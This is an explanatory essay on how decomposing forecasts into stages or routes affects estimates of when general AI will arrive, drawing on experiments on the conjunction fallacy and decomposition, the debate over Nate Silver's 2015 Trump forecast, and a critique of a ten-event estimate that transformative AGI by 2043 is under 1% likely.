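The conjunction rule of probability holds that two things together can't be more probable than either alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often break this rule, an error called the conjunction fallacy. They described a woman named Linda, who was outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and had cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second option.

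Training in statistics helped. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on a version with rating scales. Knowing the subject didn't help the physicians whom Tversky and Kahneman asked to rank lists of symptoms by likelihood. On average, 91% ranked a typical symptom together with an unlikely one above the unlikely symptom alone. For a patient with a blood clot in the lung, the physicians considered partial paralysis less likely than partial paralysis with shortness of breath.

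The experiment closest to AI forecasting took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, where most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations that year. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The average estimate, a geometric mean, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion more than tripled the estimate, even though a second event could only make the forecast less likely to come true.

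Tversky and Kahneman thought that people saw the invasion as a plausible cause of the suspension. People find it easier to judge how likely a suspension would be after an invasion than how likely it is that both will happen, and their first estimate, which is higher, may raise the second. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They asked students whether it was more probable that a Mr. F. had had a heart attack, or that he had had one and was over 55, and 58% chose the second option. The share fell to 29% when the person over 55 was an unrelated Mr. G.

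Multiplying conditional probabilities protects against this error, because a product of probabilities can't be higher than any of its factors. A forecaster who gave the invasion a 2% chance, and a suspension a 10% chance if the invasion happened, would get 0.2% for both. This is an advantage of decomposed forecasts over scenarios. A reader of *AI 2027* who judges the story by how naturally each event leads to the next can easily give the whole story too high a probability. Tversky and Kahneman still thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible.

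A forecaster may think an outcome is more likely after reading the events leading to it as a story, but less likely after reading the same events as a list of requirements.

### Listing the work left to do

The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, even when they know that similar tasks took longer in the past. According to *Backward planning*, researchers have documented it for a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks. In 2004, Kruger and Evans tested a remedy on everyday tasks such as getting ready for a date. They asked some people to list the steps of a task before predicting how long it would take. These people gave longer estimates, and the planning fallacy shrank, according to Moher's *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*.

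Later tests have been less clear. Huang (2021) randomly assigned workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform to two surveys, one of which unpacked a to-do list, and found that unpacking did not reduce the planning fallacy. In a conference poster that may help explain the mixed results, Carney (2023) found that unpacking lengthened estimates only under aleatory uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how chance events will turn out. When people are unsure about a fact that is already settled, listing the steps may make no difference. The date of general AI involves both kinds of uncertainty, since it depends on future events, such as wars and investment booms, and on unknown facts, such as how much computing power is enough.

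AI Impacts gets later dates when it asks about occupations, which fits the pattern that Kruger and Evans found, since those respondents had thought about particular jobs first. But longer estimates were more accurate in the 2004 experiments only because people's first estimates were too short. It isn't clear that AI researchers start with the same bias. If they did, their forecasts should move later as the years pass, but the 50% date for HLMI moved 18 years earlier between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. Listing the remaining work could therefore push a forecast that was already too late even later.

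### Whether the answers get better

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, tested whether decomposition improves accuracy by asking 151 students up to five questions with known answers. Some students estimated each quantity directly and others estimated its parts. One question was how many postcards Philadelphia high schools had sent in for a radio contest. Students given the decomposed version estimated the population of the area, the percentage in high school, the percentage of those who took part, and the average number of cards each participant wrote.

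The researchers measured error as a ratio, so an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low both counted as an error of 10. They made 13 comparisons, and the students who estimated the parts were significantly more accurate in nine and slightly less accurate in one. The benefit was largest for the questions that students found hardest. When estimating how much tobacco the country produced, 64% of those who answered directly were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those who answered in parts. On the easiest question, the number of families in the United States, the two methods did about equally well.

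MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that breaking a judgment into parts helps only with very large and unfamiliar numbers, which people find hard to picture. They gave ten questions to 280 people recruited through newspaper advertisements. The table shows the average error ratio (a geometric mean) for each method, where 1 is a perfect answer.

| Quantity (for the United States unless stated) | Correct answer | Error, direct | Error, in parts |
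|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
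| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.243 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition improved estimates of five of the six large numbers and worsened estimates of three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain on the large numbers as roughly twenty-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios, a more natural comparison, gives a median improvement of about four-fold. The evidence of harm is also weaker than it looks, because only the loss on the Argentine question was statistically significant on its own.

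They recommend decomposition only when the target is both very uncertain and extreme, and when people can estimate the parts more easily than the whole. To check the last condition, a forecaster can ask several people to estimate both the parts and the whole, and see which estimates vary less.

A date for general AI may not meet these conditions. The date is uncertain, but people have little trouble picturing a wait of 10 or 50 years. The amount of computing power needed fits the conditions much better, since it runs to dozens of digits. The parts would still have to be easier to judge than the whole. Few people have any idea how much it will cost to run an AI system that doesn't exist yet, while most can roughly guess the number of Americans.

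Breaking a question into parts did little to help people judge their own accuracy. Those who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, but 11% did. Those who answered in parts expected 33%, but 9% did.

More recently, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum, in *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, split yearly figures such as airline revenues into component series and forecast each separately. They had set out in advance the conditions under which this should work. Forecast error fell by more than half for the nine series that met these conditions at least partly, and hardly changed for the other three.

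### When errors cancel and when they compound

Whether decomposition improves an estimate depends heavily on whether the errors in the parts are in the same direction. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of two factors that are each 20% too high. Their product is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times the correct value, or 44% too high. If the first factor is 1.2 times its correct value and the second is its correct value divided by 1.2, the errors cancel.

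The difference grows with the length of the list. If n factors are each wrong by a typical ratio r, the product is typically wrong by about

r^√n when the errors are independent

r^n when they all point the same way

If ten factors are multiplied together and each is typically off by a ratio of 1.2, the product is off by a ratio of about 1.8 when the errors are independent and 6.2 when they all run in the same direction. A direct estimate that was off by a ratio of three would be less accurate than the product in the first case and more accurate in the second.

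Errors in the separate estimates behind a general AI forecast are unlikely to be independent. Someone who underestimates how fast AI is improving will probably be too pessimistic about algorithms, running costs and robots. Multiplying their estimates compounds that mistake, even if the arithmetic is correct.

Some decompositions average probabilities instead of multiplying them, and this makes errors more likely to shrink. The forecaster picks a related event B and combines two conditional probabilities:

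P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

For example, A could be "general AI by 2040" and B could be "today's methods are enough to build it". Suppose the forecaster knows that B has a 50% chance, and that each of the two conditional judgments is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If those errors are independent, the average is typically wrong by about 7 points, but if the forecaster is 10 points too optimistic in both judgments, the average is also 10 points too high.

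*The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) derives a general formula for the random error in a decomposed probability, based on the characteristics of its components, and uses it to compare that error with the error in a direct judgment. Random error varies from one judgment to the next, so reducing it doesn't help a forecaster who is consistently too optimistic.

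Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, later tested the averaging method on graduate business students. The students answered 32 general-knowledge questions both directly and through conditional probabilities, then repeated the questionnaire so that the researchers could see how consistent they were. The conditional method gave more consistent and more accurate answers, which the researchers attributed to smaller random errors and fewer overly extreme probabilities.

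This result supports splitting the question about general AI into scenarios more than it supports multiplying a list of prerequisites. Splitting averages two conditional probabilities, so the estimate always lies between them, whereas multiplying lowers the estimate with every uncertain prerequisite and so tends to make it more extreme.

### From everyday questions to general AI

In the accuracy experiments, the breakdowns were correct by definition. The number of postcards has to equal the number of participants multiplied by the average number each wrote. But nobody knows whether a list of prerequisites for general AI is complete, or whether every item on it is necessary, so a forecaster could estimate every item perfectly and still get the wrong answer.

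The researchers also wrote the breakdowns themselves, without knowing the answers. When Armstrong and colleagues had 11 students write their own breakdowns of two of the questions, the students did somewhat worse than 11 others who received ready-made ones, though the difference could have been due to chance. People who forecast general AI usually write their own lists, and they can see which way each new item will move the result.

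The participants in 1975, however, had about 15 minutes and couldn't look anything up. A serious forecaster can spend months, use measured values for some parts, and ask a chip engineer about hardware and an economist about wages. That may be the best reason to decompose a forecast about AI, but these experiments on unaided judgment didn't test it.

The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to forecasts of general AI than their size. The effects appeared when mechanics, physicians and professional forecasters judged matters in their own fields. But their size may differ, because the forecasters in Istanbul were estimating chances well below 1%, where a rise of a third of a percentage point was enough to triple the estimate. Someone who gives general AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 can't triple that figure, and the Istanbul results don't show how many percentage points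 a good story would add.

An experiment could directly measure how much a list changes a forecast. Researchers would give one group a list of conditions for general AI, another a list of routes to it, and a third no list. All three would get the same definition and the same date. A forecaster working alone can do a rougher version by writing both lists before settling on a number. If the number changes a lot depending on which list comes first, much of it comes from the list.

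## A forecast in six stages and the charge that multiplying misleads

In August 2015 Nate Silver, a statistician famous for his accurate election forecasts, multiplied a list of probabilities and gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Trump won the nomination the following summer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, used this forecast as a main example in his well-known warning against such multiplication, which he called the multiple-stage fallacy. People now make the same objection to forecasts of general AI that multiply the probabilities of a list of requirements.

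### Six stages at 50% each

Silver's article, "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom", divided the campaign into six stages that Trump would have to survive. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry that sets out Yudkowsky's argument, Silver gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying the six figures gives

0.5⁶ = 0.0156

or about 1.6%, which rounds to 2%.

If Trump's chance of passing each stage really was 50% once he had passed the earlier ones, his chance of winning the nomination should have doubled each time he passed one.

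| Stage | What happens | Chance of nomination after passing it |
|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | Many candidates compete for attention | 3% |
| Heightened scrutiny | Voters start to weigh strengths and weaknesses | 6% |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | The first two states vote | 12.5% |
| Winnowing | Weaker candidates drop out | 25% |
| Delegate accumulation | Candidates collect the delegates who choose the nominee | 50% |
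| Endgame | Party leaders may make a last attempt to stop him | 100% |

Silver's estimates of Trump's chances soon rose faster than the six-stage forecast implied. New America's *Democracy's Revenge* reports an estimate of about 5% in September, and Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports 12 or 13% in early January. No state had voted by then, so Trump had passed at most two stages, which gives him at most 6% on the original figures. By late March he had passed four, which gives 25%, but prediction markets, where people bet on events, put his chance at 75%.

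Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, also pointed out that all 17 of the original candidates had to gain attention, withstand scrutiny, do well in the early states and collect delegates. If each had a 1.6% chance, their chances would add up to only 27%, although somebody had to win. An equal share would have been about 6% each, and Trump was ahead in the polls. His chance could still have been 2%, with the other 16 sharing the remaining 98%. But Silver would have needed a reason to think that the stages were much harder for Trump than for his rivals, and assigning 50% to every stage doesn't provide one.

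### Yudkowsky's diagnosis

Yudkowsky accepted that a low figure might have been reasonable in August 2015, but he objected to what the six figures implied about the later stages. Anyone who had watched Trump pass the first four stages would have learned that his supporters were loyal and his rivals weak, and would have given him much better than even odds at each of the last two. Yudkowsky suspected that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015, whom most experts expected to fade, trying to collect delegates the following spring. If so, Silver used unconditional probabilities where the calculation needs conditional ones.

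Knowing the rule may not be enough to prevent this mistake, since Silver knew about conditional probability. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising event than when they see it happen. A forecaster can write "given that Trump has won the first four stages" and still estimate Trump's chances in the fifth as if he hadn't won them.

He also claims that people avoid very high probabilities. In late March the market's 75% corresponded to roughly an 80% chance that Trump would win enough delegates and a 90% chance that he would then get through the convention. Without a market to confirm them, those figures would have sounded overconfident, especially to readers familiar with research on overconfidence. If a forecaster always gives moderate figures, adding stages can push the probability of anything towards zero, and someone who wants a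 low answer has a reason to add them. Peter Bruce noted in Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* that Silver's choice of six stages was arbitrary. At 50% each, four stages would have given Trump a 6% chance and eight would have given him 0.4%.

Yudkowsky also says that people forget other routes to the outcome. Multiplying the stages' probabilities assumes that every stage is necessary, but Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam doubted that losing any one of Silver's stages would have ended a campaign. Trump lost Iowa to Ted Cruz, then won New Hampshire and stayed in the race.

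In the version of the argument that circulated in March 2016, Yudkowsky wrote that other routes didn't seem to have played a critical part in Silver's error. The wiki entry now adds that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention. That could make a large difference. Suppose that a majority of delegates settles the nomination, and that a candidate without one can still win at the convention. With Silver's 50% for each, the chance of nomination after four stages is

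0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

instead of 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%. The exact match with the market is a coincidence, but the threefold difference comes entirely from whether the last two stages are both required or either is enough.

### Ten stages, each judged a little too low

Suppose an outcome needs ten stages, and each has a 95% chance of success once the earlier ones have succeeded. The outcome then has a probability of

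0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

A cautious forecaster who thinks that 95% sounds too confident might write 85% each time, and would get

0.85¹⁰ ≈ 20%

Lowering each of the ten stages by ten percentage points, to 85%, lowers the total by forty points. Each figure looks reasonable, and it would be hard to show that 85% was wrong for an event that happens only once. A forecaster who refuses to go above 90% for any stage can't get a total above 35%, however strong the evidence. To reach a total of 90%, they would have to give each stage about 99%.

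Giving moderate figures doesn't always lower the answer, though. If a stage really has a 10% chance and the forecaster writes 20%, the product goes up. Moderate figures lower the product when the true chances are high, so this part of the charge depends on already believing that most of the stages are likely to succeed. It can't show that an outcome is likely, so someone who thinks general AI by 2040 is nearly impossible could accept everything Yudkowsky says about moderate figures and keep the same forecast.

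### A fast world or a slow one

The mistake with conditional probabilities is easier to see when all the stages depend on one unknown fact. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI progress over the next fifteen years is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that general AI requires five stages to be completed in that time. Each stage has a 95% chance if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. Once the speed is known, the stages are independent of one another.

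Taken alone, every stage has a probability halfway between 95% and 30%, or 62.5%. Multiplying five of those gives

0.625⁵ ≈ 9.5%

The correct calculation works out the probability of all five stages in each world and then averages the two:

½ × 0.95⁵ + ½ × 0.30⁵ ≈ ½ × 0.774 + ½ × 0.002 ≈ 39%

The forecaster who multiplied 62.5% five times was right about every stage separately and still got an answer four times too low.

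Conditioning corrects this, because each success is evidence that the world is fast. Before any stage has passed, the two worlds are equally likely. A fast world passes the first stage 95% of the time and a slow one 30% of the time, so after a pass the probability of a fast world is 0.95/(0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. The chance of passing the second stage is then

0.76 × 0.95 + 0.24 × 0.30 ≈ 79%

Repeating the same step for the later stages gives the figures below.

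| Stage | Probability of a fast world beforehand | Chance of passing, given all earlier passes | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 2 | 76% | 79% | 50% |
| 3 | 91% | 89% | 44% |
| 4 | 97% | 93% | 41% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% | 39% |

The product is now 39%, the same as the average over the two worlds.

A forecaster who understands this but doesn't adjust far enough will still get a low answer. If they move each conditional probability only halfway from 62.5% to its correct value, they get about 20%, roughly half the right figure. The last two correct probabilities are also above 90%, where people who dislike sounding certain are most likely to give too low a number, so both errors can lower the same forecast.

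Multiplying unconditional probabilities can also give an answer that is too high, because success at one stage can make failure at a later stage more likely. Bruce noted that this can happen from one stage of a campaign to the next. A candidate might win early votes with positions that make party leaders fight harder to stop him. Similarly, rapid progress in AI might provoke laws that delay later steps.

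### Whether multiplication is at fault

In the second example, the forecaster kept multiplying and got the right answer once the inputs were right. The chain rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem and holds however the events depend on each other. Any error must therefore come from the probabilities or from a list of events that doesn't match the outcome.

Two people can use the same list and reach very different estimates. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy estimated the risk of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 by multiplying the probabilities of three premises, and got about 5%. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, gave the same premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He suspected even this was too low, partly because he hadn't properly allowed for the multiple-stage fallacy. Both men used the same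 three premises and Soares listed several substantive disagreements, so most of the gap came from their different beliefs about AI.

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied a list of probabilities to estimate whether cryonics would work. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Yudkowsky called the post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. In jefftk (2016), *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that his figures had been conditional from the start. For instance, he had estimated the probability that the cryonics organisation would go out of business given that society hadn't already collapsed. He thought the only plausible route to revival was scanning the brain and simulating it, and he put the chance of direct physical revival below 0.1%. He also denied having wanted a low answer,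 saying he had hoped cryonics would work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up.

Kaufman conceded part of the charge. His first version had so many categories for unknown problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for "other reasons", an error he later corrected. He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully absorb what they would mean, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

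Kaufman's strongest reply was that two examples can't show that a method usually fails, and that businesses routinely use this one to predict how many people will complete a series of steps, such as visiting a website, opening an account and paying. He thinks estimating each step predicts the final number much better than guessing it directly. But a business can measure a conditional probability by counting how many of the people who opened an account went on to pay. Someone forecasting general AI has to imagine a world where the early steps have succeeded, which is where Yudkowsky expects mistakes. The method's success in business supports multiplying good conditional probabilities, but it doesn't show that people can produce them by imagination.

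### What Silver's mistake can prove

Silver's forecast is weak evidence even as a single example. An event with a 2% chance happens one time in fifty, so Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was too low. Correcting only the last two stages wouldn't have changed the forecast much either. If Trump had a 50% chance at each of the first four and then the market's 75%, his chance in August 2015 was

0.5⁴ × 0.75 ≈ 4.7%

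Traders in the market also knew how much Trump had won by and who had dropped out, neither of which Silver could have known in August. The 50% figures for the early stages largely determined the forecast, and a failure to imagine later successes can't explain the figure for the first stage.

Silver admitted "a big mistake" rather than claiming bad luck. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, which quotes the admission, reports that he blamed much of the mistake on making "educated guesses" without a statistical model. In a television interview reported by The Washington Times (2016), he said that the 2% "wasn't based on looking at polls", where Trump had always led. On that account, Silver's main error was to ignore good evidence, and a direct forecast could have gone wrong in the same way. He may also have started with a hunch that Trump had almost no chance and used the stages to illustrate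 it, which would fit the six identical figures.

Silver later suggested that 10 to 12% would have been a better starting estimate, which would have required about 69% at each stage instead of 50%. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, distrusted the new figure, which he thought was high enough to reduce Silver's embarrassment and low enough to keep his credibility. Wang had done well in January by relying on polls alone.

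Silver's history also shows the danger of learning too much from one case. Four years before he dismissed Trump, he had criticised experts for dismissing another outsider, Herman Cain, whose campaign then collapsed. Silver later said he had "over-learned" from that. A forecaster who stops multiplying probabilities because the method failed with Trump could be making the same kind of mistake.

### The reverse error

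A list of alternative routes can make an outcome look too likely, just as a list of stages can make it look too unlikely. Suppose there are ten independent ways to reach general AI by some date, each with a 5% chance. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. A forecaster who is reluctant to go as low as 5% and gives each 15% gets 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80%. These are the same numbers as in the ten-stage example, with success and failure swapped.

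Treating the routes as independent can also inflate the answer. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 70% chance of working if general AI is easy to build and a 5% chance if it is hard. If easy and hard are equally likely, each route has a 37.5% chance overall, and treating the routes as independent gives a 90% chance that at least one works. The correct figure is 61%, because if one route fails, general AI is more likely to be hard and the other routes are more likely to fail too.

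People seldom write out this calculation. More often they say that there are many routes to an outcome and conclude that it must be likely, without estimating the probability of each route or checking whether one obstacle could block them all. A forecaster who rejects a list of prerequisites because of the multiple-stage fallacy should hold a list of routes to the same standard.

### How much of the charge survives

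Yudkowsky concluded that multiplying stages is "a doomed methodology". That goes much too far, because the multiplication rule is valid and his two examples are disputed. His strongest point is about conditional probabilities, since the fast and slow worlds show that even perfect estimates for each stage on its own can give a badly wrong total. This point applies especially to general AI, where the speed of progress affects nearly every requirement. No one knows how often careful forecasters make this mistake or how far it throws off their forecasts.

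His point about moderate figures is a valid warning about long lists. A forecaster can check for the problem by merging stages. If their figures for five separate stages multiply to 10%, but they would give 35% when asked about all five together, they should find out why before publishing either number. The experiments on unpacking suggest that the two answers will often differ.

Not every list leaves out other routes, so a critic has to name a missing one and argue that it is likely enough to matter. This is easy for Silver's last two stages but much harder for Kaufman's cryonics estimate, since the alternatives Kaufman considered seemed to him even less likely than the main route.

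When multiplying gives a very small probability, the forecast also needs to allow for the chance that the whole calculation is wrong. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) considers a report that puts the risk of some catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

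The same adjustment would have helped Silver. Suppose he had been 80% sure that his stages and figures were sound, and would otherwise have given the leader in the polls a 25% chance. His forecast would have been

0.8 × 1.6% + 0.2 × 25% ≈ 6%

About four-fifths of that 6% comes from the possibility that the list was wrong.

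## Ten necessary events multiplied together

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiply ten probabilities and get a 0.4% chance of AGI by January 2043. They entered the essay in an Open Philanthropy contest that asked for this probability. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI who had won prizes in several forecasting tournaments. Later in the essay, they discuss Silver's 2% estimate for Trump as an example of how this method can go wrong.

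The contest defined AGI, roughly, as AI that people can train without great delay or expense to do "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at about the cost of a human worker or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and interpret it as AI already working on a large scale by the deadline. They set the price at $25 an hour for work equal to one person's, which must cover computing, a robot body where the job needs one, and a share of training costs.

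### The ten events

Each probability in the table assumes that the events above it have happened.

| Event by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn jobs faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
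| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Economic depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the five events about technology and production gives 1.1%. The chance of avoiding all five kinds of derailment is about 38%, which cuts that figure by 62%.

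Some of the ten figures come from smaller calculations. For war, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe conflict at 40%, mostly because of Taiwan, where nearly all advanced AI chips are made. They estimated a 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline, and multiplying the two gives the 30% they subtracted. Other figures are direct judgments, so dividing the question into parts still left smaller guesses to make. The 60% for algorithms, for example, follows a review of four problems that had resisted AI for years (walking, driving, reading medical scans and simulating a worm with 302 neurons), but the review doesn't establish why the figure should be 60% rather than 50% or 75%.

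### Where the 16% comes from

The lowest of the ten figures has the most arithmetic behind it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started with other researchers' estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, which counts one operation each time a connection between neurons fires. They multiplied this by about 1,000, because imitating one real neuron had taken a network of about 1,000 artificial ones. They multiplied again by 100, because a neuron also computes when it doesn't fire. The result was 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second.

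Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, did about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour per chip, a machine that matched the brain would have cost between $250,000 and $2.5 million an hour. Reducing that to $25 an hour required an improvement of about 100,000 times.

They expected chips to supply only a small part of it. The computing power that a dollar buys had been growing by about 27% a year, or roughly 38-fold in fifteen years. The rest would have to come from AGI that needs far less computing power than a brain. Since nobody knew how much AGI would need, they gave a 10% chance to each of ten levels, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more.

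The table combines the two estimates. It leaves out a 2% chance that chips don't improve at all.

| Operations per second that AGI needs | Chips 10 times better (50%) | 100 times (40%) | 1,000 times (6%) | 10,000 times or more (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or fewer (10%) | $2.50 or less | $0.25 or less | under $0.03 | under $0.01 |
| 10¹⁷ (10%) | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 | under $0.03 |
| 10¹⁸ (10%) | $250 | $25 | $2.50 | $0.25 or less |
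| 10¹⁹ (10%) | $2,500 | $250 | $25 | $2.50 or less |
| 10²⁰ or more (60%) | $25,000 or more | $2,500 or more | $250 or more | about $25 or more |

The cells below $25 add up to 9.8% + 4.8% + 0.8% + 0.2%, or 15.6%. Nearly two-thirds of that comes from the top row, where AGI needs very little computing power.

Several cells come to exactly $25, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders counted them as failures, which is defensible because the $25 must also cover training and robots. But those cells account for almost ten percentage points of probability, so if AGI needed a tenth of the computing power they assumed, the 16% would become about 25%. Sanders said in the online discussion of the essay that he could be persuaded to lower the brain estimate by a factor of ten or even a hundred, and that this would add 10 to 20 points.

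Critics there thought the brain estimate was much further off. One pointed out that programs already matched people on many tests of vision while using millions of times less computing power than the estimate implied for the visual parts of the brain. Sanders replied that he didn't think AI had to imitate neurons. The even spread over ten levels allows for much more efficient programs, but it also makes AGI as likely to need the computing power of 100,000 brains as that of a hundred-thousandth of one, which takes little account of how existing programs perform.

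### Compared with direct judgment

The contest judges had already answered the same question directly, with probabilities from about 10% to about 45%. The product is 25 times lower than the bottom of that range and more than 100 times lower than the top.

If ten steps are equally likely, each needs a probability of 79% for the total to reach 10%, and 93% for it to reach 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose figures with a geometric mean of 58%. They invited readers to substitute their own numbers and warned that even 10% would be hard to reach. Treating robots and mass production as certain and giving cheap running costs an 80% chance produces a total of only 7%. Doubling all five technical figures, up to a maximum of 100%, and ruling out any deliberate slowdown produces 14%.

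They had themselves expected a total below 10%, but the product, a fraction of 1%, surprised them. They decided to trust the calculation, arguing that intuition tends to underestimate the combined effect of many requirements. The experiments on unpacking suggest another explanation, that a long list of obstacles lowers a person's estimate whether or not it should. In an appendix they list twenty ways the world could miss transformative AGI and two ways it could get there, which would suggest a starting guess of 9%. They admit that someone who listed two failures and twenty successes could start from 91%.

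They also repeated the calculation for 2100 to show that the method can give a high answer. Because the later deadline allows more time, they dropped the event about fast learning and raised the other estimates, which gave a result of 41%. This shows that the low result for 2043 comes from the deadline and the estimates, not just from the number of events, but it doesn't show that the 2043 estimates are right.

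Even a reader who accepts every estimate should allow for a mistake in the method. Suppose the probability is 10%, the lowest of the judges' figures, if the calculation is unsound. To keep the overall probability below 1%, the reader must then be at least 94% sure that the calculation is sound, which is a lot of confidence to place in ten uncertain estimates and an untested list.

### How much comes from the target

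Some critics thought the essay answered a less important question, because AI could transform research or become dangerous long before it could do nearly every job cheaply. Sanders agreed that he would have given higher probabilities for AI as smart as people, or for AI that doubled the world economy. He and Allyn-Feuer used a strict definition because the contest had set one.

The contest asked for AI that "can" be trained to do the work, but they also required the AI to be doing it. They pictured machines performing about a tenth of the world's work, or a trillion hours a year. A judge who only required AI that could do the work would have been forecasting an event with fewer requirements.

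Removing events from the product shows how much each requirement matters.

| Target or assumption | Probability by 2043 |
|---|---|
| All ten events | 0.4% |
| No mass production of chips and power | 0.9% |
| No mass production and no robots | 1.4% |
| No mass production, no robots and no price limit | 9% |

Mass deployment and robots therefore explain only a small part of the gap between the essay and the judges, and the price limit explains far more. With all three requirements removed, the product is the probability of AGI that can learn jobs quickly but may be too expensive to use widely. That probability is 9%, close to the lowest of the judges' figures.

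### Whether the probabilities are really conditional

Many readers objected that the events are correlated, since the same advances in AI would help with algorithms, running costs, robots and chip factories. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this, and say that their figures already assume success at the earlier steps. Otherwise, they say, their 46% for chips and power would have been much lower. They suggest that anyone who thinks several events will either all happen or all fail should keep the probability of the least likely one and set the others to 100%. Doing this for all five technical events leaves 16%, which the derailment events reduce to 6%.

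They described the rule correctly but may not have followed it. One critic noticed that they used American history to estimate a 10% chance of a depression in twenty years, then gave the same 10% for a world on its way to transformative AGI. An economy in which AI already did much of the work might be far less prone to depression, or more so, but it would be surprising if the risk were exactly the same. Another critic said that if chip production had grown enormously, much less of it would depend on Taiwan. Sanders called this a great criticism and agreed that the estimate might rely too much on where factories were in 2023.

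The 46% for chips and power has a similar problem, and the essay's own numbers reveal it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered seven levels of need, from under 100,000 silicon wafers to over a billion, and gave each a one-in-seven chance. They then estimated the chance that industry could supply the wafers and electricity for each level, and averaged the results:

(98% + 98% + 86% + 34% + 3% + 0% + 0%) / 7 ≈ 46%

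But by this point in the list, the work is supposed to cost less than $25 an hour. A wafer holds about 50 chips, and renting them at $2.50 an hour each costs about $1.1 million a year. At that rate, a hundred million wafers would cost $110 trillion a year. Spread over a trillion hours of work, that is $110 an hour for computing alone.

The essay assumes that future chips will do more for the same price, so the three highest levels contradict the condition that running costs have already fallen below $25. Removing them leaves four levels with an average of 79%. Including them is the mistake with conditional probabilities that Yudkowsky described. Correcting it raises the overall probability only from 0.4% to 0.7%, because the other nine figures are unchanged.

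### Order in time and order in the argument

Another objection is that derailment events such as war can no longer prevent transformative AGI once the first five events have happened, because it already exists by then. The first five events also have a joint probability of only about 1%, so if they happen by 2043, they will probably happen just before the deadline and leave little time for anything to go wrong afterwards.

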